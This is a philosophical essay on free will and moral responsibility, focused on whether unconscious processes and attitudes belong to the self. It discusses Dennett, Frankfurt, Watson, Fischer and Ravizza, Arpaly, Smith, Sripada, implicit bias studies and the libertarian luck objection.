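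Someone lying in bed may like both the idea of herself getting up and the feel of the pillow. She says she wanted to get up but the pillow was too comfortable, as if it had overpowered her. Byrnes also describes a man trying to quit smoking who empties a bag, takes a cigarette and puts everything else back. The man might say he did it unthinkingly, which is a strange way to describe a plan with several steps.

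The Active Self also seems to be where decisions begin, with no earlier cause. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, a later post in the same series, Byrnes suggests that this is why people feel slightly diminished when they hear that a hormone from the stomach makes them want food. They may feel insulted to hear that their love of justice depends on neurons a centimetre or two away from the ones that respond to the hormone.

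This would explain Harris's observation that saying "that is also me" does little to restore the feeling of authorship. But Byrnes also argues that the Active Self corresponds to nothing in the brain, which would make the feeling an unreliable guide to where a person ends. His explanation is a hypothesis, based on everyday cases and a general theory of how brains learn. If it is right, whether a motive feels foreign depends partly on whether the person likes the thought of herself having it. The voter might well disown her trust in certain faces as soon as she heard about it, because it is embarrassing, but her disowning it would be poor evidence that it was never hers.

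### Morris's sleepwalker

Before Harris's book appeared, the philosopher Stephen Morris had raised a problem for Dennett's larger self. If the self includes the sophisticated unconscious processes that start everyday actions, Morris asks, why doesn't it include the ones that lead a man to kill someone while sleepwalking? If it does, Dennett would seem to have to say that the killer acted freely.

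Morris finds a reply for Dennett in *Freedom Evolves*, where Dennett argues that rational people accept a system of punishment in return for the benefits of living in a society with rules. A person is culpable if he is willing, or ought to be willing, to accept punishment for what he did. The sleepwalker presumably would not accept it, so he is not culpable. But according to Morris, he would refuse because he believes the killing was outside his control. The test therefore presupposes some account of control and cannot replace it.

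Dennett's review of Harris suggests a better answer. He writes that the people eligible for punishment are those with a general ability to respond rationally to reasons such as warnings, threats and promises. He says "thank you" out of habit, unaware of what in his brain makes him say it, but he would have overridden the habit if he had had a reason to. He contrasts a bridge player who thoughtlessly plays her ace with a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card. The player could have played the six, in the sense that she would have done so if its advantages had occurred to her, while nothing about the state of the game could make the doll play it. A defender can say that the sleepwalker is temporarily too much like the doll to respond to reasons.

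Including unconscious processes in the self blocks Harris's inference from "she was unaware of it" to "she did not do it", but it doesn't show which of those processes give a person control. The processes behind the killing are inside the sleepwalker's head, just as the processes behind a backhand are inside the tennis player's. The difference between the cases has to be whether the processes respond to reasons.

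Morris's other objection concerns desert. He imagines a man brought up to believe that any commoner who touches royal property must die. The man drinks from a plain cup he finds by a river. It is the king's lost cup, so guards seize him, and he agrees that they must execute him. Hardly anyone would say he deserves this punishment, even though he accepts it. Dennett could reply that the man ought not to accept it, since he had no way of knowing whose cup it was. But then Dennett needs to say which punishments people ought to accept, and his answer appeals to the benefits of having a practice of punishment.

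A hard determinist, who thinks that determinism is true and rules out free will, can agree with that. Morris concludes that the dispute between Dennett and the hard determinists has become "wholly verbal", and he cites a passage in *Freedom Evolves* where Dennett concedes this about his dispute with any hard determinist who shares his moral outlook. Morris thinks that people want free will to justify punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it, and that the target of this punishment is an inner self in control of the brain, which Dennett says does not exist.

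Brincker (2015), in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, reports that many others also read Dennett as a hard determinist in effect. Dennett responds that people have real options from their own limited point of view, and that this is the freedom worth caring about. Hard determinists can accept that people have such options, but they deny that having them is enough to make people deserve praise or blame.

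### Facts, the word "I" and desert

Harris and Dennett disagree little about how the brain works. Both accept that unconscious events lead up to conscious choices and that conscious choices affect what happens next. They disagree about what ordinary people believe about their own freedom, which surveys can help answer. Surveys are less useful for testing Harris's claim that the feeling of authorship disappears under close attention, because that depends on what people find when they carefully observe their own experience.

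The argument over the coffee is mostly about the word "I". "My brain chose coffee for me" and "I chose coffee, for reasons I can't fully explain" describe the same choice. Using "I" to mean only the conscious witness suits a description of what choosing is like, but it suits questions about free will badly, because a pure witness could not make a promise, practise a backhand or do anything else that people might praise or blame. Dennett has the stronger argument here, though a reader could accept his use of "I" and still wonder how much control the person has.

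Whether people deserve punishment is a separate question from what the self is, so one can agree with Dennett about the self and with Harris about punishment. An essayist on the forum LessWrong takes both positions in a defence of free will against Harris, which *Contra Myself on Free Will* later summarized and partly criticized. The essayist argues that the process of weighing and choosing between options belongs to the person, even though she did not choose what shaped it, but that retribution and hatred make no sense because nobody is the ultimate author of that process.

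Harris thinks that hatred becomes irrational once one understands how a person became who they are. He asks readers to consider the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer as a six-year-old boy. Harris would still lock up dangerous people, but only for the effects of doing so. He accuses Dennett of wanting to punish people for reasons that have little to do with good consequences.

That seems to misread Dennett, who compares punishment to the red card in soccer and says that one can defend even the idea of just deserts by its consequences. A player sent off for a vicious tackle deserves the card under the rules, and the rules exist because they make the game better. This is weaker than basic desert, which would justify blame even if the blame did no good. Harris could accept Dennett's argument and add that it gives nobody a reason to hate the player.

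## Accounts that make a desire one's own by endorsement

On Dennett's account, the self can include everything from a tennis player's backhand to a sleepwalker's violence. If it does, something else has to distinguish the processes a person can answer for. Other compatibilists, including Frankfurt and Watson, count a desire as fully a person's own only if she endorses it.

Frankfurt supports this by comparing the mind with the body. He begins *Identification and Externality* (1977) with the difference between raising an arm to give a signal and having it jerk upwards in a spasm. Both are movements of the person's body, but she makes only the first. Frankfurt thinks that passions and thoughts can also occur in a person without being hers in the strict sense. He calls it a "gross literal truth" that they are hers and nobody else's, but the same is true of the spasm. *Reasons and Passions* (Scanlon,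 2002) quotes this passage at length.

Frankfurt also describes movements that are neither actions nor things that merely happen to a person. Someone idly drumming her fingers on a table is not performing an action, in his sense, but she is making the movements. Much unconscious behavior resembles this. Suppose a woman driving home turns left at the usual junction while thinking about a quarrel with her sister. She is certainly active, but it is less clear what would make the turn her own in the way that a considered choice is.

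### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt proposed a test in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug in order to understand his patients, but have no wish to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in cases where people want a particular desire to move them to act. He calls this kind of want a second-order volition, and he calls the desire that actually moves a person that person's will. Someone with no second-order volitions is a "wanton", who may reason well about how to get what he wants but does not care which of his desires moves him to act.

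Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. By taking that side, he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws from the craving. He can therefore sensibly say that the force moving him is not his, although the craving is literally his desire. The wanton addict takes no side. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for taking it, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

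In *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, Sripada (2017) points out that both addicts lack control over what they do but differ in how far their actions express the self. A theory that bases responsibility on control should treat them alike, but Frankfurt treats them differently.

Endorsement need not be a conscious act. Frankfurt says that desires can be unconscious and that people can be mistaken about their own. He also says that some people are moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort. The driver can be like that on an ordinary evening. She wants to get home and is content for that desire to move her, so the turn is her own even though she gives it no thought. If she had meant to drive straight on to the pharmacy, she would want a different desire to move her, and the turn would not express the will she wants.

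However, even an unconscious endorsement must be an endorsement of something. The driver knows that she usually goes this way, but the voter in the polling booth doesn't know that a face is swaying her, so she has probably taken no stance towards its influence. It is reasonable to ask what stance she would take if she found out, but that replaces Frankfurt's test with a hypothetical one.

### Watson's objection and his alternative

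Watson asks in *Free Agency* (1975) why a person could not be a wanton about her second-order desires too. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him to act, but that want is only one more desire in the conflict, and adding it doesn't explain why any one of the desires represents him. A third-order desire in favor of the second-order one would raise the same question.

Watson answers by distinguishing what people value from what they merely desire. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in acting on the urge, so it gives them no reason that other reasons would have to outweigh. Upbringing can also produce such desires. A woman may see no justification for staying in her marriage and still recoil from divorce because she grew up thinking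 it wicked.

On Watson's account, a person's values and her beliefs about the facts together yield judgements about what she should do. If what moves her to act conflicts with those judgements, and she cannot change that, she acts intentionally but not freely. Watson thinks values have an authority that second-order desires lack, because nobody can step back from all her values at once. She can reject some of her aims only by relying on others, and without any she would have no point of view from which to judge. He also thinks Frankfurt gets the usual order of thought wrong, because people mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and only sometimes which of their desires should move them to act.

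For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good life. This is a test of what she values, so the driver doesn't have to state any values at the junction. Her ordinary turn towards home fits her values well enough. The turn away from the pharmacy conflicts with her judgement about what to do that evening, but it would be odd to call her unfree in the way a kleptomaniac is, since she would have driven straight on if she had remembered. Watson admits that his distinction does not by itself separate weakness of will from compulsion, and it does not separate forgetfulness from either.

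His account also puts a person's rejected desires outside her standpoint, although some philosophers think that these can express her just as well.

### Ending the regress

Frankfurt foresaw the objection that endorsement might require endless higher orders of desire. He replied in the 1971 paper that a person who commits herself decisively to a desire settles the matter at every level. Watson considers this arbitrary, since the person has simply refused to go on to higher orders.

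Frankfurt later compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has done the calculation twice may stop because she is confident that further checks would give the same answer, rather than because she is tired. The comparison works well for beliefs but is less convincing for someone torn between two desires, because there may be no correct answer for repeated reflection to confirm.

Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes Frankfurt's later view that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no inclination to change how things stand among her desires. Satisfaction is the absence of a wish for change rather than a further attitude, so it needs no endorsement of its own. It also needs no conscious act. But a depressed or exhausted person may have no inclination to change anything, and her resignation hardly makes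 a craving her own. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the analysis fails because it still depends on people's attitudes towards their own desires, and he proposes an objective account instead.

Michael Bratman argues that a person identifies with a desire when she decides to treat it as a reason in her practical thinking and then does so. These decisions can become policies, such as never counting irritation as a reason when she marks her students' essays. Plans and policies tie together what a person does over months and years, and Bratman thinks this role gives them the authority to settle whether a desire is her own. The exhausted person who has stopped resisting a craving may have no policy of counting it as a reason.

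This suits the driver's habit particularly well. When she moved house, she settled on a route so that she wouldn't have to think about it every evening. When she turns left while thinking about her sister, she is carrying out her plan the way she meant to. On the evening of the pharmacy trip she has a more specific plan, and the old routine interferes with it.

A case from David Velleman tests whether the decision must be conscious. A man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His remarks become sharper, the friend answers in kind, and they part in anger. Later he realises that small grievances had built up over the preceding weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and it seems to him that his resentment was speaking, not he. Bratman can reply that the man unconsciously decided to end the friendship but never decided to treat his resentment as a reason for ending it. If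 so, an unconscious decision is not enough for endorsement. Endorsement may still be unconscious, though, because a policy of treating something as a reason could also form gradually without the person noticing.

### Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza focus on the process that produces an action, which they call its mechanism, rather than on desires. On their account, a person has "guidance control" of an action when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons.

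A moderately responsive mechanism has to be both receptive and reactive to reasons. The test keeps the kind of mechanism the same and varies the reasons. Receptivity is the regular pattern of recognising reasons, including moral ones, mentioned earlier in connection with Levy. A driver who would see a knee-deep flood as a reason not to turn left, but not a waist-deep one, would not be receptive. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the agent would do otherwise because of such a reason. Fischer and Ravizza deliberately ask for much less reactivity than receptivity, because someone who knows that she ought to leave a party, but stays, should not escape responsibility by reacting poorly to reasons she recognises.

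The mechanism becomes her own when she takes responsibility for it. She must see that her choices affect the world, accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for how she uses this power, and base these views on appropriate evidence. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, describes the result as an attitude towards a kind of process, in which the person sees herself as the agent of the behavior that such processes produce. Children ordinarily acquire this attitude as adults scold and thank them.

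An unconscious habit can pass both tests. If workmen had closed the road, the driver would have gone straight on, and if a child had stepped off the kerb, she would have braked. She has also long accepted that her driving is her doing, including the stretches she cannot remember, and that other people may blame her if she drives badly. This is a standing attitude, so she doesn't have to renew it at each junction or know how her brain produces the turn. The voter could likewise take responsibility for how she ordinarily makes up her mind, without knowing every influence on it. If her response to faces is part of that process, it may be hers on this account even though she has never had the chance to endorse it.

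It is hard to say when the mechanism has stayed the same. A barrier across the road would probably make the driver pay attention. Her conscious thinking may then be what responds to the barrier, and the habit itself may be as inflexible as Levy takes routine gear changes to be. Fischer and Ravizza can describe the mechanism more broadly, as habit plus the background monitoring that brings her attention back when something is wrong. That is a natural description of how people drive, but they have no general rule for deciding how broadly to describe a mechanism.

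The lack of a rule also causes trouble in the case of Luke, the agoraphobic man from the opening section. Suppose he would leave his house if it caught fire. He then reacts to at least one reason, so he seems to have guidance control when he stays in and misses his daughter's wedding. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that the fire would trigger a different mechanism from the one that normally keeps him indoors, but a critic can say the same about the driver and the barrier. The two cases differ in how easily the person would do something else, which suggests that the theory should require more than a single possible reaction.

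The pharmacy trip is less of a problem for Fischer and Ravizza. The driver controlled the turn, in their sense, but didn't realise that she was forgetting something. They treat knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility, so whether her sick husband may blame her for coming home without his prescription depends on whether she should have remembered it.

Alfred Mele used a character named Phil to show an odd consequence of their ownership condition. As *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza 2000) retells the case, Phil becomes a committed hard determinist and concludes that moral responsibility is a useful myth, though he doesn't think of himself as out of control. If he no longer sees himself as a fair target of blame, he seems to have stopped taking responsibility, and it would be strange if he had lost ownership of his driving by reading philosophy. The condition could instead require only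 that he see himself as the agent, but ownership would then no longer be a matter of taking *moral* responsibility.

### When someone else installs the endorsement

A technician could alter the driver's brain overnight so that she wakes with a strong desire to turn left past a certain shop and also wants that desire to move her. She would then pass Frankfurt's test, just as the willing addict does.

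Frankfurt accepts this. He says that if someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both of them may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. Each is fully, though not solely, responsible for the light. The comparison shows that another person's involvement need not reduce one's own responsibility. But neither person at the switches got their will from the other, whereas the driver's new will came entirely from the technician.

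In his introduction to a 1982 collection, Watson objected that the contented citizens of *Brave New World* might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. He added in a footnote that the problem also applies to his own theory, since a regime that can implant desires can also implant values. Bratman's theory seems to face the same problem if only the present role of a person's policies matters.

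Fischer and Ravizza's account handles this better because it makes ownership depend on a person's history. The driver took responsibility for her old habits, but not for a process that a technician installed while she slept. If the technician also implants the belief that she is the agent of that process, the belief does not rest on appropriate evidence. Mele suggests a different historical test, based on whether she acquired her values in a way that bypassed her capacity to evaluate them.

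Sceptics can reply, as Harris did with his four-year-old, that the driver's original values are no more her own doing than the implanted ones. The usual answer is that upbringing normally leaves a child increasingly able to question what she has learned, whereas the technician gives the driver no such opportunity. This difference is real, but it would not satisfy Strawson.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two things. Scanlon distinguishes when an attitude is a fair basis for judging someone from when it is part of who she is, and he thinks Frankfurt's interest gradually moved towards the second question. Twenty years after the operation, the driver may have built friendships and a career around an implanted value, and by then it could well be part of who she is. Her history seems to matter much more to whether she deserves blame for acting on that value the morning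 after the operation.

### Second-order desires as a product of practice

Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, also think history matters, but they mean a person's own history of practice. They combine Frankfurt's hierarchy with the Stoic idea that freedom comes in degrees and takes years of discipline. A heroin addict desperate for the next dose is near the least free end of their scale, and someone with decades of meditation practice is near the most free end. On their account, freedom depends on the ability to notice an impulse, judge it and gradually change which impulses arise, so a single decision is weak evidence of how free a person is.

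They reply to the regress with the example of a parent who wants to play with her children and also wants to attend a workshop abroad that would help her career. By weighing these desires, she discovers which she wants to strengthen, given the kind of person she hopes to become. This plausibly describes how second-order desires arise, but it does not answer Watson, who wanted to know why the desire that emerges from such weighing has more authority than the one it defeats. Their best answer would be that the winning desire reflects her long-held values, which is close to Watson's theory with Bratman's emphasis on continuity.

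Some studies link mindfulness to better impulse control, and others show that personality keeps changing well into adulthood, so it is reasonable to think that people can train themselves to want different things. But much of the evidence on mindfulness is correlational, and people who already control their impulses well may find it easier to keep meditating. Even a successful training study would show only that people can acquire the ability, and we would still need an argument that the ability amounts to free will.

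Unlike Frankfurt, Wittmann and colleagues say that choosing freely requires a mindful state of attention, which counts against calling the driver's unthinking turn free. But they also adopt the neuroscientist Peter Tse's idea that people can set criteria in advance for how they will respond later. After forgetting the prescription, the driver might resolve to let the church before the junction remind her of the pharmacy. If she drives straight on the next evening, still preoccupied with her sister, the conscious part of her control is the resolution she made the night before.

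## Accounts that count unconscious attitudes as one's own

Frankfurt and Watson give people a way to disown desires they reject, but Sigmund Freud thought people were not entitled to do so. In a short 1925 essay on moral responsibility for the content of dreams, he discusses the selfish, sadistic and incestuous wishes that he believed lay behind many dreams, including those of respectable people. Freud argues that dreamers who find such a wish in themselves must take responsibility for it, because it is part of them unless alien spirits sent the dream.

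Some earlier writers had been more lenient. Haffner, whom Freud quotes in *The Interpretation of Dreams*, held that dreams can be neither virtuous nor sinful because our thinking and willing lose their basis in reality during sleep. He still believed that people could bring sinful dreams on themselves, and so had a duty to cleanse their minds before going to bed. Haffner thus traces responsibility to an earlier waking choice, as Levy does with the ferry pilot who knew that his mind wandered. In the 1925 essay, Freud instead holds that the wish itself belongs to the dreamer, whatever he did before bed.

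Part of Freud's reasoning is biological. By then he had divided the mind into an ego, which deals with the outside world, and an id, from which the drives come. He admits that a repressed wish belongs to the id, but he argues that the ego grew out of the id and remains under its influence, so he thinks it hopeless to separate them for any practical purpose. This argument would count far too much as the dreamer's own, since his liver is also part of the same organism.

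Freud's better argument is that a disowned wish can still affect the dreamer's waking life, by disturbing his actions and confusing his feelings until other people complain. He then has good reason to treat the wish as his, because he is the one who must deal with it. This does not yet justify blaming him for having it, and Freud leaves lawyers to draw a narrower boundary of the self for legal purposes.

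### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, argue that an action expresses a person to the degree that the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated into her whole personality. These states are better integrated the deeper they are and the less they conflict with her other deep states. Arpaly and Schroeder deny that the self is a privileged part of the mind, such as reason or higher-order desire. An appetite can be as well integrated as a principle, and either can be unconscious.

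Their main evidence is what they call inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's best judgement, and it is inverse when the judgement is wrong and the action is right. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery, but he believes that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none and decides to turn him in. When the chance comes, he finds that he can't, and he despises himself for being weak. On Gary Watson's theory, Huck does not act freely, yet most readers think he deserves praise.

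Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argues that whether Huck Finn deserves praise for not betraying Jim depends on what moved him. Jonathan Bennett had read Huck as merely soft-hearted, a boy who cannot bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if a "purely atavistic mechanism" held him back, like the human tendency to favor animals with big eyes, because he would not be acting for a reason. But the novel supports another reading. On the raft Huck keeps noticing, without thinking it over, that Jim talks as he does and shares his superstitions and his ignorance. To his own surprise, he apologizes to Jim. When he gets the chance to betray Jim, he is reluctant largely because he has come to see him as a person.

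On this reading, Huck acts for the reason that makes his action right, without knowing that it is the right reason or that he is acting on it. Arpaly credits him with a concern for Jim. She says he has no belief, even an unconscious one, that helping Jim is right. She thinks people can care deeply about something without endorsing the concern or even being aware of it. Its depth shows in what they feel and notice, and in how much it takes to stop them acting on it.

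She tests this against the case of Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record attacks of compassion for the victims of the Nazi regime. He called them weakness and overcame them fairly easily. If one evening he were too tired to resist and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany for the same reason that moved Huck, Arpaly thinks he would deserve almost no praise. His compassion is shallow, because he acts on it only when exhausted, and it conflicts with a deep racism, whereas Huck doesn't need to be tired to act on his concern for Jim.

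The comparison works well, but it relies on knowing that Huck's racist opinions are shallow, even though he grew up with them and has never doubted them. Arpaly takes the strength of his concern for Jim as evidence that his racism is shallow, which would be circular if the only evidence of that strength were that he acted on it. His apology and his behavior on the rest of the journey provide further evidence. This kind of evidence is often harder to get for real people, and Arpaly warns that even deep concerns don't make behavior very predictable.

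The voter in the polling booth could be like either version of Huck. If certain facial proportions attract her the way big eyes do, the attraction gives her no reason for her vote and reveals little about her. If the candidate's face looked tough to her, and she has long wanted a tough leader without admitting it, her vote expresses something much more central to her personality.

### Smith on forgotten birthdays

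Angela Smith begins her 2005 defence of responsibility for attitudes by describing how she forgot a close friend's birthday. She had not decided to forget it, and she did not know at the time that she was doing anything wrong. She still apologised, and it would have been odd to tell her friend that nobody was at fault.

Smith argues that what people notice, remember and feel usually reflects their judgements about what matters, even if those judgements are not conscious or carefully considered. On her "rational relations view", an attitude is a person's own, in the sense that matters for responsibility, when it rationally depends on such judgements, and others can then in principle ask the person to justify it. Smith gives the example of a hearing test she failed as a child, which embarrassed her, although nobody could have asked for her reasons for hearing badly. By contrast, someone who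 calls her selfish challenges how much weight she gives to other people's interests, and she can either defend herself or admit that she was wrong.

Sher would also hold her responsible for forgetting the birthday, but he requires only that her characteristic psychology caused the lapse. Smith requires the lapse to reflect a judgement, because a person's psychology also causes things that reflect none, such as tension headaches. Smith's view also leaves room for innocent forgetting. A woman who forgets a birthday in the week of her father's funeral may value the friendship as much as ever. Her friend could reasonably ask for an explanation, and hearing about the funeral would remove the complaint.

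In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy objects to attributionism, the family of views that includes Smith's, on the grounds that a person can have a bad attitude without being to blame for it. Attributionists hold that a lack of control excuses someone only when it means that her action does not reflect where she stands on questions of value. Levy thinks control matters more than that. Suppose a man has absorbed his family's contempt for the poor and has never had a real opportunity to question it. Smith would say that he is open to moral criticism, because the contempt contains a judgement he can be asked to defend. She leaves little room for a distinction between bad people and blameworthy ones, and counts this in favor of her view because it avoids treating people as passive victims of their own characters.

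The dispute depends partly on what blame involves. David Shoemaker argues that our moral practices contain three different conceptions of responsibility. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies by defending a unified account. But it seems easier to justify demanding someone's reasons than to justify the claim that he deserves to suffer for what he did. A critic who ties free will to basic desert can agree that the contemptuous man owes people an answer, but doubt that the man had the control needed to deserve anything worse.

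### Sripada on what people care about

Chandra Sripada places the self in a person's cares instead of her judgements. In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller summarises what makes something a care. A man who cares about his son wants the boy to do well for the boy's own sake, and would not want to stop caring. He tends to judge that what helps his son is good, and his mood rises and falls with his son's fortunes. Any state that plays this whole role is a care, whether or not he approves of it, and he can be wrong about which cares he has. Sripada describes a man with a puritanical upbringing who believes that he cares about sexual propriety, when he only wants to please his family and church.

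Sripada holds that an action expresses the self when one of the person's cares helps to motivate it; a care that merely causes the action is not enough. Suppose a man worries about his son, who is missing in Afghanistan, until his head aches and he takes an aspirin. His love for his son caused him to take it, but taking it does not express that love. A care can also motivate someone without their awareness. A woman who cares about other people's happiness smiles at a stranger, enjoys the smile she gets back and gradually gets into the habit of smiling at everyone. She might be astonished to see herself doing it on video, but Sripada still counts each smile as an expression of who she is.

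Sripada differs from Arpaly and Schroeder about inner conflict. They think an action expresses a person less when it conflicts with the person's other deep attitudes. Sripada thinks the self can contain conflicting cares, and that an action needs support from only one of them. On his view, if a woman who loves her husband but is also vain flirts with a colleague, the flirting is fully hers.

This makes it hard to excuse addicts. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that on Sripada's account, people struggling to recover are responsible for their relapses. Sripada replies that Frankfurt's unwilling addict cares about pleasure but ranks his health and relationships far above it, so taking the drug does not express his self. But the flirting wife may also rank her marriage far above attention from colleagues, so Sripada needs to explain why ranking excuses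 the addict but not her.

Rudy-Hiller challenges Sripada's account by changing Huck's story. In the new version, Huck overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in, acting on a belief he has absorbed from the people around him. None of his cares supports the betrayal, so on Sripada's account he isn't responsible for it. Yet he seems clearly to blame. A defender could say that Huck must care a little about property, or about fitting in. Rudy-Hiller answers that one can redescribe almost any action this way, including the unwilling addict's, and that norms can move people who don't care about them. For example, someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to her.

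This is a serious problem for anyone who makes the deep self a condition of all responsibility. It is less of a problem for the claim that unconscious cares belong to a person. Huck's concern for Jim could be more truly his own than his opinions about property, and he could still deserve blame for acting on those opinions.

### Implicit bias

Implicit bias is a harder case for these accounts than the attitudes discussed so far, most of which a person might be glad to discover. For example, a manager might sincerely believe in treating applicants equally but rate the same CV lower when the name suggests that the applicant is Black. Arpaly mentions similar people, who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race approaches.

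The case for saying that the biased rating expresses the manager goes like this.

1. An attitude can be a person's own even if she is unaware of it or rejects it, as Huck's concern for Jim was.
2. The manager's bias affects what she notices, how she feels and what she does, as her other attitudes do.
3. So the bias is one of her own attitudes.
4. An action that one of her own attitudes motivates expresses her, and other people may criticise her for it.

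Michael Brownstein defended a version of this argument in 2016. He argued that biased behavior can reflect what a person cares about even when she does not know that she cares. Sripada's account also appears in *The responsible self in the face of situationist and automaticity challenges* as an alternative to the view that only conscious states belong to the real self.

Levy rejects the third step. In a 2015 paper he describes implicit attitudes as "patchy endorsements". He argues that they have some of the structure of beliefs but respond to only some kinds of evidence, and that they connect too poorly with the rest of what a person thinks to count as her view of anything. He therefore denies that the manager is directly to blame for the bias in her rating, just as he excuses people for hidden sexism in hiring.

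Experiments support calling implicit attitudes "patchy", since new information changes them in some cases but not others. Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji (2006) told people about two imaginary tribes, one good and one bad, and later told them to swap the descriptions. The participants' stated preferences reversed, but their implicit preferences largely stayed the same. In a study by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015), participants read about a man who broke into his neighbors' houses, then learned that he was rescuing children from a fire. This time the implicit evaluations reversed too.

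But Huck's concern for Jim is also patchy. It never affects his beliefs about slavery or property, so if being isolated from a person's other beliefs means an attitude isn't theirs, Huck's best quality is not his own. Levy could reply that Huck at least knows he is protecting a friend, which is part of what makes his action good. The manager knows nothing comparable about her rating. That reply explains why Huck deserves praise and the manager doesn't deserve blame, but the explanation now depends on what each of them is aware of rather than on whose attitude it is.

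The second step of the argument needs evidence that a bias is a lasting feature of a person and that it affects what she does. Most of the research uses quick sorting tasks such as the Implicit Association Test, which can measure whether someone is faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) tested the same people one to two months apart and found that their implicit scores correlated at about 0.54, compared with about 0.75 for direct questions on the same topics. Benedek Kurdi and colleagues (2019) combined 217 reports and found that implicit scores correlated on average at only about 0.1 with behavior towards members of other groups, though results varied widely between studies. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) reviewed nearly 500 experiments that tried to change implicit scores and found little sign that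 changing the scores changed behavior.

A correlation of 0.1 means that the scores account for about 1% of the differences in behavior, so a single test result is very weak evidence about the manager's character. She may still have a bias that the test measures poorly, and her ratings of several hundred CVs would be much better evidence. A small average bias could harm many applicants even if nobody can tell which managers have it.

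If the pattern in her ratings is real, the accounts lead to different conclusions. Arpaly and Schroeder would ask how deep the bias goes. On their view, a faint association that conflicts with a lifelong commitment to equality reveals little about her, but it would reveal more if she also felt uneasy around Black colleagues and regularly forgot their suggestions. Smith would ask whether the low ratings reflect a judgement, perhaps that such applicants are less competent, that she holds in practice but denies in words. For Sripada, a mere association lacks the emotions and commitment that make up a care, but it might serve a care she does have, such as feeling comfortable among people like herself.

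Whatever they say about her first ratings, if she learns of the pattern, could easily have someone remove the names from the CVs and doesn't bother, even Levy can blame her for that choice.

### Digestion, reflexes and tics

An account that lets unconscious processes belong to the self needs a way to exclude digestion. Freud's appeal to a single organism cannot exclude it, since digestion happens in the same organism. Arpaly and Schroeder's test can, because it applies to actions motivated by beliefs and desires, which motivate neither digestion nor the knee-jerk reflex.

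Smith doesn't count reflexes as a person's own because they don't depend on judgements about reasons. It makes no sense to ask a woman to justify her knee jerk, and she couldn't change it by reconsidering. Stubborn fears are a problem for this principle, because someone who is convinced that house spiders are harmless may still be terrified of them. Either she still judges them dangerous at some level, which is hard to show without assuming it, or the fear is no more hers than the knee jerk. Sripada holds that the fear isn't her own if the sight of a spider triggers it directly and nothing she cares about supports it.

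Sripada's distinction between causing and motivating also deals with a harder example, in which the father of the missing soldier gets an upset stomach from worry. His love for his son caused the upset stomach, but nothing he cares about motivated it.

Tics are less clear-cut. Many people with Tourette syndrome feel an uncomfortable urge before a tic, can hold it back for a while and feel relief afterwards. If a man shouts an insult as a tic, the insult need not reflect any judgement or care of his, so Smith and Sripada can both say that its content is not his own. But he does care about relief, so on Sripada's account letting the tic out could express him, much as scratching an itch does, even though the insult does not. Smith could ask why he didn't wait until he had left the room, and "I couldn't hold it any longer" would be a good answer.

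## Libertarian accounts and where they place the undetermined event

Frankfurt, Smith and Sripada could all be right about which attitudes belong to a person even if causes before her birth had fixed every one of those attitudes. Libertarians think freedom also requires that, at some point, the past leave open what a person will do. Some place that point early, while thoughts are still coming to mind, so unconscious processing can supply the undetermined event. Others place it at the moment of decision. If that decision must also be conscious, an unconscious influence on its outcome makes the person less free.

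### The luck objection

Wherever libertarians place the undetermined event, critics reply that it makes the decision a matter of luck. Mele (2017), in *Two Libertarian Theories*, discusses a man called Bob, who must choose between tossing a coin straight away, which is right, and cheating. Suppose that Bob decides at noon to cheat, and that nothing before noon determined that he would. Critics would say that his decision was then a matter of luck.

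1. With the same laws of nature and exactly the same past, Bob could have decided at noon to toss the coin.
2. So nothing about Bob before noon, including his character and his reasons, accounts for his deciding one way and not the other.
3. So the difference between the two outcomes is just luck.
4. If only luck separates his decision from the opposite one, he is not responsible for it.

In the nineteenth century, William James used a similar comparison to defend chance. Information Philosopher's *Two Stage Models* quotes a passage in which he imagines himself in two universes, walking through Divinity Avenue in one and Oxford Street in the other. He challenges determinists to look at both from outside and say which walk is the irrational accident. Neither walk looks irrational, just as either decision would make sense coming from Bob.

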